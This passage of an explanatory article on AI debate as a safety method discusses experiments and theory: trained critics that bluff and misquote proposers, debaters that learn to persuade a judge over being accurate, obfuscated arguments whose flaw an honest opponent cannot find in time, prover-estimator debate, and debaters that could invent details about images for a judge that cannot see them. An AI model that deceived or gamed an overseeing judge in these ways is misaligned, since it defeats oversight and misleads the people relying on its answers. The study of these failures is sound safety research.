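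The extra turn did not make the debaters more honest. Critics bluffed and claimed the proposer had said things it had not, and proposers answered with more aggressive language. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a reply, perhaps because the reply prompted it to return to the solution.

In another test, the proposer's prompt included an instruction to give a wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts overrode this instruction, and peak accuracy was about as high as without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that has learned to mislead may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

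In another experiment, a critic was rewarded based on the correct answers, while the solutions were kept fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. But when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Learning to recognise the truth was easier for the critic than learning to convince this judge of it, so making the experts more knowledgeable may not be enough.

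### Does the critic need to be trained?

If a prompted critic works as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of the judge hacking by critics. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with a judge.

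Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the pool at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are N responses and a response ranks kth from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% in a random draw. This increase imitates how training makes rewarded responses more common.

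On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference on these problems, on visual-reasoning puzzles, or on formal mathematical proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than AI feedback alone, and they consider it essential to train the critic together with the proposer. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-n selection treats each question separately, so it cannot simulate a proposer that learns a trick on one question and uses it on the next. A proposer trained long enough might find tricks that a fixed critic never learns to expose. Arcadia's researchers also caution that their samples were too noisy to detect small benefits from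 a better critic.

### Arguments that nobody can fault in time

Even a perfectly trained opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. The prime-number debate in the 2018 theory worked because the honest expert could count the primes in each half of the range and name the half with the wrong count. In an obfuscated argument, the honest expert knows that something is wrong but cannot find the error in a reasonable time.

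Suppose N is a 300-digit number that is the product of two 150-digit primes. A dishonest expert claims that N is prime, which would mean that no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The judge can check only whether one given number divides another. The honest opponent can run a fast test that shows N is not prime, but the test does not produce a divisor for the judge to check.

The dishonest expert splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but to identify the false one at every split, the opponent would have to find the divisor. Nobody knows a practical way to do that for well-chosen numbers of this size. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 500 splits, and an opponent that guesses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of still following the false claim after 20.

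The dishonest expert doesn't know where the divisor is either, but still wins if the judge accepts every argument that the opponent cannot refute. A judge that instead rejects every long argument it cannot check in full also rejects sound ones.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem in debates that break a hard question into simpler ones. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each a probability of being true, without having to say which one is false. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

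In the example, suppose the prover divides the range into ten parts and claims that none contains a divisor. The estimator knows that exactly one part contains a divisor. If it considers the parts equally likely, it gives the claim about each part a probability of 90% and the whole claim a probability of zero. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong. It can't reliably do that without knowing where the divisor is, so not knowing now puts the prover at a disadvantage.

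The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true, and each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. If each step is 99.99% likely, that rises to about 90%. An estimator that cannot distinguish 99.9% from 99.99% cannot judge this argument, so a prover with a true but unstable argument may fail to win.

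In theory, an honest debater with a stable argument can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided the judge can check the small claims at the end of the debate. However, training may not find the strategies that make this possible.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou present what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with reinforcement learning, on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but in the subtitle they still describe the study as one of "incentive misalignment".

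### Trained debaters and a judge that cannot see

We can only infer what training would do to debaters who describe images to a judge who can't see them. The players in Vision-Zero's spy game trained on votes about their descriptions, but the voters had seen the image. The mathematics experiments are not a close match either, because their judge could read the whole problem and often solve it.

An honest opponent could expose some false claims about an image using only words, but not others:

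| False claim | What the opponent can point to | Could a blind judge tell? |
|---|---|---|
| There are two grey cars and one minivan, so there are fewer cars | The arithmetic | Yes |
| The sign has six letters and reads "HOTEL" | The spelling | Yes |
| It is midday in the tropics, and the shadows are much longer than the people | General knowledge about the sun | Usually |
| The blue umbrella is above the black one | The opponent's own description | No |
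| Nobody in the crowd is wearing a hat | A hat that the opponent says it sees | No |

The first three claims conflict with something the judge already knows or can work out. For the last two, the judge has only the debaters' conflicting accounts. Cross-examination might expose a wholly invented scene, but a careful liar can describe the photograph accurately except for the position of one umbrella.

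On questions like the last two, p and q may be almost equal. The average reward then hardly depends on how often the proposer is right, and the proposer can raise it mainly by becoming more persuasive. A dataset with both kinds of question would reward accuracy on some and persuasion on the others.

Persuasive habits may also carry over to new problems more easily than accurate perception does. Kenton and colleagues found that training with rewards from a judge generalized better than training with rewards for correct answers. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses, which tend to be the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If a blind judge trusts detailed descriptions, a debater could learn to invent details about any photograph, but learning to read spatial relations would not help it count hats.

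When a prompted critic agrees with a description, the judge has a clue that the description is true. The judge would also lose this clue if the critic were trained to win, because the critic would probably dispute true descriptions too, as the mathematics critics came to do.

Genuine crops would help with the last two rows if the judge could see them. A crop showing someone in a hat would refute the claim that nobody is wearing one, and a crop containing both umbrellas would show which is higher. Prover-estimator debate would still need such evidence. In most photographs, an honest opponent can find a false detail just by looking, but has difficulty proving to the judge that it is false. Breaking the dispute into smaller claims might end with a claim about the colour of a single patch, which a blind judge could not check either.
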